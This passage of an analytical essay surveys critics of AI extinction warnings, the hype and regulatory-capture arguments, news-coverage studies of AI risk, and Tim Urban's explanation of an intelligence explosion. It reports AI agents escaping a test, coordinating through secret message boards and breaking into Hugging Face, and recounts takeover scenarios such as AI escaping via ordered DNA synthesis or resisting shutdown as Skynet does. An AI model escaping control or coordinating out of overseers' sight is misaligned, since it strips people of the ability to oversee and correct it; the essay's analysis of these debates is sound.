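Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and Gebru told The Markup that researchers who uncover harms are "extremely under-resourced". The weak point is the assumption that resources spent on extinction risk would otherwise go to present harms. A donor motivated by fear that everyone will die may not fund audits of hiring software if someone talks him out of that fear. The argument works better for a legislature, which has limited time for AI, although fear of extinction might persuade it to spend more time on the subject. Whether reading about extinction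 makes people care less about present harms is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a moral version of the argument. In remarks quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter yet. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, similarly calls being able to ignore active harms a privilege. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to wait, but someone can worry about extinction and still support a law against biased hiring software today.

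In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru told Duran that she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he didn't regard climate change as the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Gebru thinks billionaires have such fears because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them. That might explain why Musk worries, but he could still be right.

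Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, suspects that the AI industry talks about existential risk as a deliberate strategy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) opens with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where American cigarette executives decided to ask for more research rather than fight the evidence against smoking directly. AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with possible future risks instead. The comparison is a little strained, because AI executives have publicly warned that their products might wipe out humanity, while cigarette executives gave no such warning about theirs. Both tactics could still delay rules on products already on sale. The best evidence that this has happened with AI would be a rule on present harms that failed because officials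 were preoccupied with extinction.

The same critics also make a *hype argument*, which is that the warnings bring the companies money because a machine that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and investors and governments pay for power. Richard Seymour writes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such a machine also sounds worth a massive share of society's resources. According to Fortune (2023), Bender thought the pause letter fed the hype while claiming to point out the dangers. Her version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, since a sincere warning can also advertise a product.

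Gebru says the warnings contain a "coded message" that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both predictions to a group of related movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, which they call TESCREAL after the movements' initials. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they needed the acronym because connecting each person to each ideology by name was unmanageable. Gebru was mostly interested in the influence of eugenics.

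This history gives readers a reason not to count every warning from those circles as a separate opinion, but it doesn't make the warnings false. Turing and Good described machines taking control or exterminating humanity half a century before effective altruism existed.

### Critics of moral panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, focuses more on the people who frighten journalists than on the companies. She sets out her case in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has long used the word "technopanic" for episodes in which fear of a new technology leads to bad rules.

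Weiss-Blatt begins by claiming that the story of existential risk from AI comes from a small, rich community. She names the rationalists, who gather around the online forum LessWrong, and the effective altruists. Their biggest funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a former billionaire who is now a felon. In the titles of her articles, she puts effective altruists' spending on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars and a cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute at $665 million.

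The money is real, but the public didn't need it to become interested in thinking machines. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* describes how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, compared the company's LaMDA system in 2022 to an eight-year-old who happens to know physics. Reporters covered his claim, setting off a worldwide discussion of whether chatbots have feelings that hadn't fully faded when ChatGPT appeared.

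Weiss-Blatt also quotes a 2024 claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. She offers this as evidence of the community's reach, but it also counts against the hype argument, because executives who took these ideas from a forum or a book may well believe their own warnings.

She also claims that reporters leave all this out. Frightening stories attract readers, and a *Guardian* writer said his article on worst cases had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Weiss-Blatt wants newsrooms to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the person's work. She also wants them to cover outcomes between utopia and apocalypse, stop describing AI as if it had human motives, and quote balanced experts instead of the loudest pessimists. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods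 And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticises a documentary for putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

Some reporting does need this sort of checking. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* takes apart the claim that half of all AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered the question about humans failing to control AI, and 81 gave a figure of 10 percent or more. Half of 162 people had become half of a profession. (The other researchers might have given higher answers or lower ones.)

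Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* says that the Tarbell Center, which gives grants to journalists, pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it funds. Dossier concludes that the money buys apocalyptic coverage, but a grant alone doesn't show that a story is slanted. To show this, someone would have to compare the funded articles with unfunded ones from the same newsrooms. It is hard to object to disclosing funding, provided reporters do it for optimists too.

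The argument also depends on the danger being small, and Weiss-Blatt spends little time on that. She calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" and then writes that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" because the community cares about keeping up its storyline. Their validity matters a lot to everyone else. If people benefit from giving a warning, that is a good reason to check the evidence before acting on it, but a bad reason to ignore it.

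*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists predicted catastrophes that never came, such as the population bomb and peak oil. It also includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, when Covid-19 killed seven million. That is an odd example of a false alarm, because the pandemic did come, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. The record of failed predictions is a reason to doubt new ones, but it can't rule out human extinction, because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of it.

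Finally, Weiss-Blatt claims that frightened legislators write bad laws. She argues that people who believe the species is at stake will consider almost anything, and lists proposals for computer surveillance, an end to open-source models and government control of laboratories. Some of these would be terrible laws if the danger were imaginary, but if it were real, one would have to ask whether they would reduce it and what harm they would do. Gebru also worries about haste. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she complained in September 2026 that the time between a company's technical announcement and a bill from Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter.

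### Industry and political critics

Sacks was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and later started a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. In January 2026, he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026). On this view, warnings make voters and officials pessimistic, which leads officials to pass rules that slow American companies and let China get ahead.

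When Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A more basic disagreement is over what a country would gain by winning the race. If the five-step argument is right, superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it first, so the United States would gain nothing by beating China to it. MIRI wants a worldwide halt for this reason. Sacks's argument is much stronger if the danger is small, but the race isn't evidence that it is.

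In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. It is reasonable to think that regulation burdens small companies more. If complying with a law costs 5 million dollars a year, a company with 10 billion in revenue loses 0.05 percent of it, and a start-up with 10 million loses half.

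The Decoder links the dispute to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on disclosure and whistleblower protection. The accusation that Anthropic is trying to crush small competitors depends on the law applying to start-ups. But its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it seems poorly suited to that purpose. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues.

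Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump make the same charge, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund much of the safety movement, have a conflict of interest because they were early investors in Anthropic. The super PACs have one too, since Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns about AI risk, denied that advocates are trying to help the AI labs. But he saw "a real risk" of many people in the movement being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

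These critics have also done the most to spread the word "doomer". Before the AI debate, people used it for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applied it to the campaigners behind the 2023 pause letter. Sacks later blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, and David Krueger put the word in the title of his memoir.

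The meaning of "doomer" has broadened. Bove describes the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do more harm than good. Gebru would fit that definition, though she thinks talk of extinction is nonsense. People can use the broader label to answer a complaint about data centres or biased software as if it were a prediction of doom.

### Do the warnings help the companies?

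AI companies have many reasons to exaggerate the danger. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says critics can reasonably suspect the companies of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture. But the companies can hardly avoid suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that when companies say future AI could be vastly more powerful, people naturally ask why they are racing to build it. A company would look worse if it kept quiet about a danger its own staff believed in.

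A missile maker can advertise its product's destructive power because customers expect to use it on others, but extinction caused by AI would kill the customers too. Investors might ignore that and hear only that the product is powerful, but politicians also hear the warnings. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* concludes that if the warnings of September 2026 were marketing, the effort was "a massive failure", because they led to calls for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed rapid growth to justify selling shares to the public.

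In November 2026 Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" as their share sales approached, and were now using it as an excuse not to go ahead with them. A company might well want a flattering excuse. But if her theory can explain warnings both as advertising for a share sale and as an excuse for delaying one, it's hard to think of anything the companies could do that would count against it.

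OpenAI evidently doesn't regard every warning about AI as free publicity. Its chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023, but by 2026 the company was backing a super PAC that attacks people who give similar warnings. OpenAI may like the reputation for power but not the laws that come with it.

The heads of AI laboratories signed the extinction statement, but people with less commercial interest in AI supported it too. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Goudarzi (2023) lists as an emeritus professor, also signed. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he had resigned from Google that year to speak more freely about the dangers. Krueger, an academic, says the statement was his idea.

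A little arithmetic shows why it matters who is speaking. Suppose a reader puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 percent. She thinks an AI company would issue warnings with a probability of 0.9 if it were real and 0.8 if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a company's warning should move her to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.11.$$

If AI executives warn of danger to promote their companies, as the hype argument holds, a reader learns almost nothing from Sam Altman's warnings and has good reason to ignore them. The argument is a poor reason to ignore professors such as Geoffrey Hinton. A reader might start by putting the chance of real danger at 10 percent. If she thinks a professor would warn with a probability of 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it weren't, his warning should raise her estimate to 25 percent. A second professor's warning should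 raise it by less if he got the idea from the same book.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic caused the panic of September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. That accusation is harder to explain as advertising for the companies, but Big Technology observes that whistleblowers can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

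Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) says that one of Moskovitz's foundations gave Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022, and that three well-known campaigners reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) treats this as the launch of a planned campaign. Coxon said "Not at all" when asked on television whether he had worked with any third parties.

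Campaigners tend to repost people who agree with them, so the speed of the reposts proves little. Even a planned announcement could be sincere. Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves Coxon's claims. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger also backed him, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* reports that several thousand employees of AI laboratories had already signed a letter asking for a managed slowdown. Their jobs depend on the industry's growth, so they are unlikely to be asking for a slowdown as a sales technique.

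All this is evidence that many of the people giving warnings mean them, but they may still be wrong. Computertrends also notes that many researchers put the risk far lower, or at zero, and Big Technology calls the percentages guesswork. Building a language model doesn't make someone an authority on how societies lose control of technology. In Prospect, Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert, greeting industry insiders with awe while putting critics in a "sceptics box".

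Prospect goes further and suggests that the men who build AI enjoy thinking of it as too brilliant to be safe. Vanity could affect academics as well as executives, but Krueger says that most AI researchers were annoyed by talk of extinction throughout the decade before ChatGPT, so such talk can't have flattered them much.

### What the critics said after the incidents of 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a test had escaped its control and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through secret message boards. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own agents.

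In August, Sacks repeated his claim that Amodei's strategy was regulatory capture, according to Fortune. Gebru also kept her earlier view. On 1 October, two days after technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, she said in an interview that the companies were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman, 2026). The White House agreement fits her complaint fairly well, but Anthropic's support for a binding law in California does not.

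Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* describes a later CNN interview in which she held the same position and added that treating AI purely as a security matter can take decisions about it away from the public. Gary Marcus, an AI analyst, accepts that the technology carries many real risks. But Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. He preferred a senator's letter demanding answers from OpenAI about its security lapses.

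The incidents divided the political left. Jacobin published its attack on extinction talk that month, while The Nation, another left-wing magazine, ran *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The Nation's article urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. It quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who said the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

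Gebru and Cotra can accept the same facts about the attack. The agents pursued an aim that OpenAI did not want, which supports the fourth step of the argument, about goals. But they did not display superhuman intelligence, as The Nation acknowledges, and the break-in is no evidence that AI systems can improve themselves without limit. A critic can therefore reject the prediction of extinction and still think the incident was serious. Calling the software "faulty" is not very reassuring, though, because a fault that leads software to break into other companies becomes more dangerous as the software gets better at breaking in.

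## Does news coverage exaggerate existential risk or neglect it?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of "AI panic", thinks reporters give far too much coverage to predictions of doom. Andrea Miotti, whose group pays video makers to cover the danger, thinks most people have hardly heard of it. Both could be partly right, because a newspaper might print very few stories about extinction but put them on its front page.

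Several teams have counted what newspapers print about AI, and existential risk takes up a small part of it. Whether that part is too small depends on how likely extinction is, which we can't learn from counting articles. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent will think almost every newspaper neglects the subject, while someone who puts it at zero will object to every story about it. But researchers can use the counts to test narrower complaints, such as the claim that talk of extinction pushes present harms out of the news.

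### About one article in fourteen

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest count. It uses English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, dated between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised and categorised every harm it found in 42,853 articles. It found at least one in 16,312 of them.

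| Kind of risk | Share of the articles that report a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (the economy, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (overreliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive images, hate speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several harms. Existential risk appeared in roughly 1,180 articles, which is about 7 percent of the articles that reported a harm but less than 3 percent of all the articles about AI. People who quote the study should say which group of articles their percentage refers to.

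Ranking fifth out of six also means less than it seems to, because the researchers started with twelve categories and dropped six that GPT-4o was too poor at recognising. In the six they kept, it found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders had found. When the researchers checked 1,060 of its decisions, they found that it had put about 15 percent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The existential category is also fairly broad. It includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, so the share of articles about human extinction itself is probably lower.

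Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction has crowded present harms out of the press. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent of the harm articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk, and economic harms appeared in 25 percent. Press coverage doesn't measure readers' concern, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The environment is the strongest evidence for crowding out, since it got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. But nothing in the study suggests that editors would have covered water and electricity use more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

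A bigger weakness is that paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading about three quarters of the articles they had identified. Their sample therefore leans towards sites that are free to read, and subscription newspapers may cover AI differently.

The team also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of the harm articles in right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent of those in left-wing outlets. The figure for right-wing outlets in Oceania was 23.1 percent, but those outlets supplied very few articles.

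A second study of the same period, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 12,385 articles that report harms, drawn from six countries. This time the researchers used a classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with seven broad categories. Extinction has no category of its own and falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with ordinary malfunctions. About 20 percent of the American articles were in that category.

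In this category, left-wing American outlets worried that AI was too weak, for example because ChatGPT relies on crude safeguards that users can easily break, while right-wing outlets worried that it might become strong enough to wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation. The 20 percent figure doesn't show this difference, because it includes both Timnit Gebru's complaint about "faulty" software and Yudkowsky's about unstoppable software.

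Allaham and colleagues illustrate the difference with quotations but don't say how many articles fit each description. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. The two studies collected articles in much the same way over the same months, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. Together they suggest that existential risk had not become a left-wing or right-wing issue by late 2024, though it perhaps leaned slightly to the right. That is mildly good news for campaigners who fear that publicity will make the issue partisan.

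### More news about AI, and gloomier news

Even if existential risk is a small share of the coverage of AI risks, it can still be the subject of many stories, because that coverage has grown quickly. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tracks articles about AI risks of every kind in *The Wall Street Journal*. They rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022.

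AI appeared in about 10 percent of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, and climate change appeared in about 2 percent, according to *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026). In the 27-country sample, just under 3 percent of AI stories mentioned existential risk. If that share still held in these outlets, about one news story in 360 would mention existential risk, and seven times as many stories would mention climate change. This is a rough guess because it combines different outlets and years.

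The most recent detailed count is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), an analysis of 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets between January and June 2026. Sanchis did the analysis for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations departments. Mentions of AI's opportunities still outnumbered mentions of its risks by two to one, although the gap had narrowed since 2025. The tone changed more, with the share of negative coverage rising from 13 to 28 percent and the share of positive coverage falling from 57 to 47 percent.

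Fears of extinction did not make the coverage gloomier. CARMA follows sixteen storylines, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control", but neither was among the four biggest in early 2026. Those were that AI makes people productive, that it needs guardrails, that it is a trusted partner and that countries are in an arms race over it. In Sanchis's list of objections to AI in the press, general ethical concerns came first with 32 percent, followed by job losses with 13 percent, and extinction is not listed separately.

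In 2025 the loss of human oversight was the leading risk in CARMA's count, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in the first half of 2026. Then in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a panic about extinction. Anyone who extends the count to those months will have to decide how to classify the break-in, which was both a cybercrime and a case of AI systems acting outside human control. Counting it only as cybercrime could make it look as if the press lost interest in loss of control just as it became a real problem.

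### Why the complaints don't match the counts

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing coverage from different periods. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered AI cautiously, focusing on its present uses and paying little attention to visions of the future. Three graduate students coded 208 articles by hand for the study. But the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the study can't show that Weiss-Blatt was wrong about coverage in 2023.

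It is still a useful picture of the press before the public warnings. Of the 208 articles, 53 percent mentioned AI's shortcomings, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly ever appeared, and when it did, the writer was usually criticising it as hype. Critics at the time were accusing the press of spreading excitement about AI, a year before the accusations that it was spreading panic. One of the articles, by Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, urged journalists to stop being dazzled by "seemingly magical AI systems".

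Earlier research fits this picture. Fast and Horvitz, cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), studied thirty years of *The New York Times* and found growing worry about losing control of AI alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare. Chuan and colleagues found that in American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, the share of negative coverage rose as AI got more attention. Nguyen and Hekman found that before ChatGPT, English-language media mostly wrote about AI's expected benefits. So worry about AI was growing before 2022, but it started low and coverage was still mainly optimistic.

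Headlines are another reason for the mismatch. Weiss-Blatt's article in Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which were often sensational and tended to stress warnings. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites research on British headlines that swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. The 27-country study used the full text of articles, so people who mostly read headlines see more frightening coverage than the study measured.

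In Weiss-Blatt's article, Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication at Northwestern University, complains of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". He and two other researchers later found existential risk in 7 percent of harm articles. The complaint and the finding are compatible, because even a few articles can spread a film-like scare if everybody reads them.

Most counts treat a front-page story and a paragraph on page 30 as equal. Suppose a news site publishes 100 articles about AI in a month and three of them mention extinction. If all the articles have the same number of readers, 3 percent of the reading is about articles that mention it. But frightening articles can draw far more readers, as the *Guardian* writer found. If each of the three has five times the usual readership, the share is

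$$\frac{3 \times 5}{3 \times 5 + 97} \approx 13\%.$$

If three of 100 articles about AI discuss existential risk, and one of those three leads the front page and gets 100 times as many readers as each of the other articles, then the three together get about half of all views. Researchers counting articles would still report 3 percent, even though readers would say the news was full of doom.

In the spring of 2023, the statement on extinction risk from AI, signed by the heads of the leading laboratories, was probably front-page news for a day or two before the same newspapers went back to writing about homework, copyright and chip makers. Trippenbach and colleagues think the statement has won more public and media attention than any other attempt to warn people about AI. They also point out that much of the prominent coverage since ChatGPT has gone to warnings from authority figures.

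How researchers measure news coverage can also determine whether it looks optimistic or pessimistic. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) analysed 1,588 articles twice. The articles were from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and covered the two years up to November 2022. Eleven people first coded the arguments by hand. Software then grouped the words of each article into topics and judged whether they were positive or negative.

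The most common theme with both methods was progress, meaning what AI can do for people or to them, but it made up only about a third of the total. The human coders found mainly favourable arguments about progress and the economy, while the software found mainly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this difference to the software, which can't identify who is arguing for what. For example, an article about AI that spots tumours early is good news, but it contains many words like "cancer" and "death". A researcher who relied on such software could report a lot of negative coverage that readers would not consider negative.

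### Who gets quoted

Nielsen thinks the usual fault of AI reporting is that journalists believe the industry. He cites a 2018 study of British news by Brennen and colleagues, in which nearly 60 percent of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from companies, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of thirty studies found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. Nielsen grants that some reporters write about killer robots and make wild claims about extinction, but he considers this the smaller problem.

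The people an article quotes do seem to affect its tone. In the three American dailies, Vicsek and colleagues checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, either as university researchers developing it or as companies selling it. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted none. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which stressed the costs.

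The interested sources may not have swayed the reporters, since the story may determine both the tone and the sources. A reporter writing about a new medical scanner will naturally phone the people who made it, but one writing about a wrongful arrest will not. In about a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties, the costs still predominated, usually because the journalist had added criticism. In the eight newspapers that Zai and colleagues studied, journalists themselves made 63 percent of the arguments about AI.

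By 2026 executives had become more prominent. According to Sanchis, chief executives made up 30 percent of the most prominent commentators on AI, and other senior executives made up another 25 percent. Academics made up 14 percent, and think tanks and non-profits 3 percent. Among the leading individual voices, all of them heads of companies, Elon Musk had 30 percent of the coverage, Sam Altman 28 percent and Dario Amodei 17 percent. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) put Amodei's share at 4 percent in 2025. His share rose after his company clashed with the American government over military uses of AI.

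All three men have said in public that AI could end in catastrophe, which helps explain how one critic can call the coverage industry-led while another calls it doom-laden. A story that quotes Musk on the demon or Altman on extinction fits both descriptions. The coverage also makes it hard for readers to judge the warnings, because the professors, whose word should count for more, get much less space.

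Weiss-Blatt's complaint about disclosure applies to a different group, researchers at non-profits. When a newspaper quotes Altman, it says that he runs OpenAI, so readers can infer his interests. But they can't tell from a non-profit researcher's job title who pays the salary. The newspaper could name the main funder in about ten words. The studies by Vicsek and Zai record who spoke and, in Vicsek's case, who had a stake in the product. Neither measures how often reporters disclosed such interests, so they can't show whether people who warn about extinction face less scrutiny than people who sell software.

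### How much of the argument reaches readers

The 7 percent includes any article that mentions existential risk, whether it gives the argument or only a single alarming sentence. Finding out how much of the five-step argument the coverage includes requires looking at particular stories and pictures.

The picture that AI researchers complain about most is a still from the *Terminator* films. Nielsen mentions articles about killer robots illustrated with a photograph of the T-600, a humanoid machine from the films, and reports that computer scientists in the industry complain privately about coverage "obsessed with 'killer robots'". The image of a metal skeleton with red eyes conveys the last of the five steps, that machines overpower people. It also suggests that they do so with guns and out of malice, and that people would see them coming.

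A viewer who remembers the plot of the films knows more of the argument for existential risk than a reader who glances at a photograph of the skeleton. In *Terminator 2*, a military computer system called Skynet learns at an accelerating rate until its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. The plot includes very fast improvement, and Skynet fights back because people have got in its way, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about switches. It leaves out AI that designs better AI. A photograph of a data centre would be more accurate than the skeleton, but hardly anyone would look at it, so an editor who wants to illustrate existential risk has few better pictures.

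Yudkowsky made the argument himself in a March 2023 *Time* article that called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that if somebody builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Much of the article covers the fourth and fifth steps, arguing that the AI would not need to hate people to use the atoms they are made of, and that it could get out of its computers by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. He also wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, a proposal that readers who disliked the argument could discuss more easily than the argument itself.

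In June the magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I picked out, and asked how real the risk was. The cover gave the conclusion without the argument for it. That is fair journalism, since a cover has room for about ten words and the argument can go inside. But far more people see a cover than read the articles. The only reason it gave those who read no further to believe in existential risk was that a respectable magazine had taken it seriously.

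The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian paper *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers often likened AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. Magalhães and Smit describe the coverage as a "technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, and journalists take part while reporting on it. They reject the common charge that journalists simply hyped AI.

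In this drama, AI's arrival is unavoidable and only its effects are uncertain. Magalhães thinks journalists served the interests of the big technology companies by telling the story this way, and that they should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance to how AI is being developed and rolled out. He probably isn't thinking of MIRI, but his criticism helps MIRI's case. A reader who learns that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that nobody can stop it has no reason to write to a politician. The comparison ought to suggest that governments can act, because they have negotiated treaties to limit nuclear weapons and sent inspectors to check compliance.

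## What bloggers and video makers keep and lose when they explain an intelligence explosion

Newspapers seldom have room for all five steps of the argument, but bloggers can write at any length. In January 2015 Tim Urban published *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part article as long as a short book, on his blog Wait But Why. He was new to the subject, and he explained it with a time traveller, a growth curve, a staircase and a robot that writes notes to customers. Vaughan thought that ideas with many parts get garbled as they spread. Urban's article is a test of that claim under favourable conditions, because he had all the space he wanted and tried hard to be accurate.

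### The time traveller and the growth curve

Urban begins the first part, which Gizmodo Australia republished, by imagining a man from 1750 brought to the present and shown cars, phones and recorded music. The man might die of shock. To shock someone else as much by bringing them to 1750, he would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, because a person from 1500 wouldn't be shocked enough. A hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC might well die on seeing the cities and ships of 1750. To do the same to someone else, the hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. Urban calls each jump a "Die Progress Unit" and points out that the jumps keep getting shorter. In a later talk, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the man from 1750 was George Washington.

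The three jumps last roughly 100,000 years, 13,750 years and 265 years. The second is about a seventh as long as the first, and the third is about a fiftieth as long as the second. Urban suggests that the next might take a couple of decades. Three intervals are weak evidence for a law of history, especially when each is defined by the amount of change that would kill an imaginary man.

The time traveller doesn't belong to any of the five steps, because everyone in the story has the same kind of brain and no machine designs a better machine. Urban uses him to make step three feel less strange, since compounding gains have apparently happened before. *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) disputes this precedent. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, liked Urban's article but published a long list of corrections to it. He wrote that progress may have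 sped up in information technology but perhaps not in energy or transport, and that several writers think innovation in general has slowed. He added that most of Urban's argument doesn't depend on who is right.

The growth curve is more directly about step three. A stick figure stands on a line labelled human progress, just before the line turns almost straight up. The figure can see only the gentle slope behind it. Urban says people expect the next thirty years to resemble the last thirty because they think in straight lines. Trippenbach and colleagues later blamed this bias for the failure of warnings.

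Urban drew the steep part himself, and a line that is about to level off can look the same from where the figure stands. He acknowledges that technologies tend to follow an S-shaped path of slow growth, fast growth and levelling off. But he uses the S-shape to explain why the years from 2008 to 2015 seemed rather quiet, and suggests that a new spurt may be on its way. It is hard to see what could count against the curve if fast progress confirms it and slow progress is treated as a lull before the next spurt.

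Urban gives one sentence, in the second part of his article, to the best reason to doubt the curve. Doubters might say that each advance in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last, so the difficulty cancels out the growth. He then moves on with "And so on." Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had treated this as the central open question when he asked whether intelligence has a k above or below one. Urban's readers learn that the gains compound but little about why anyone thinks they would.

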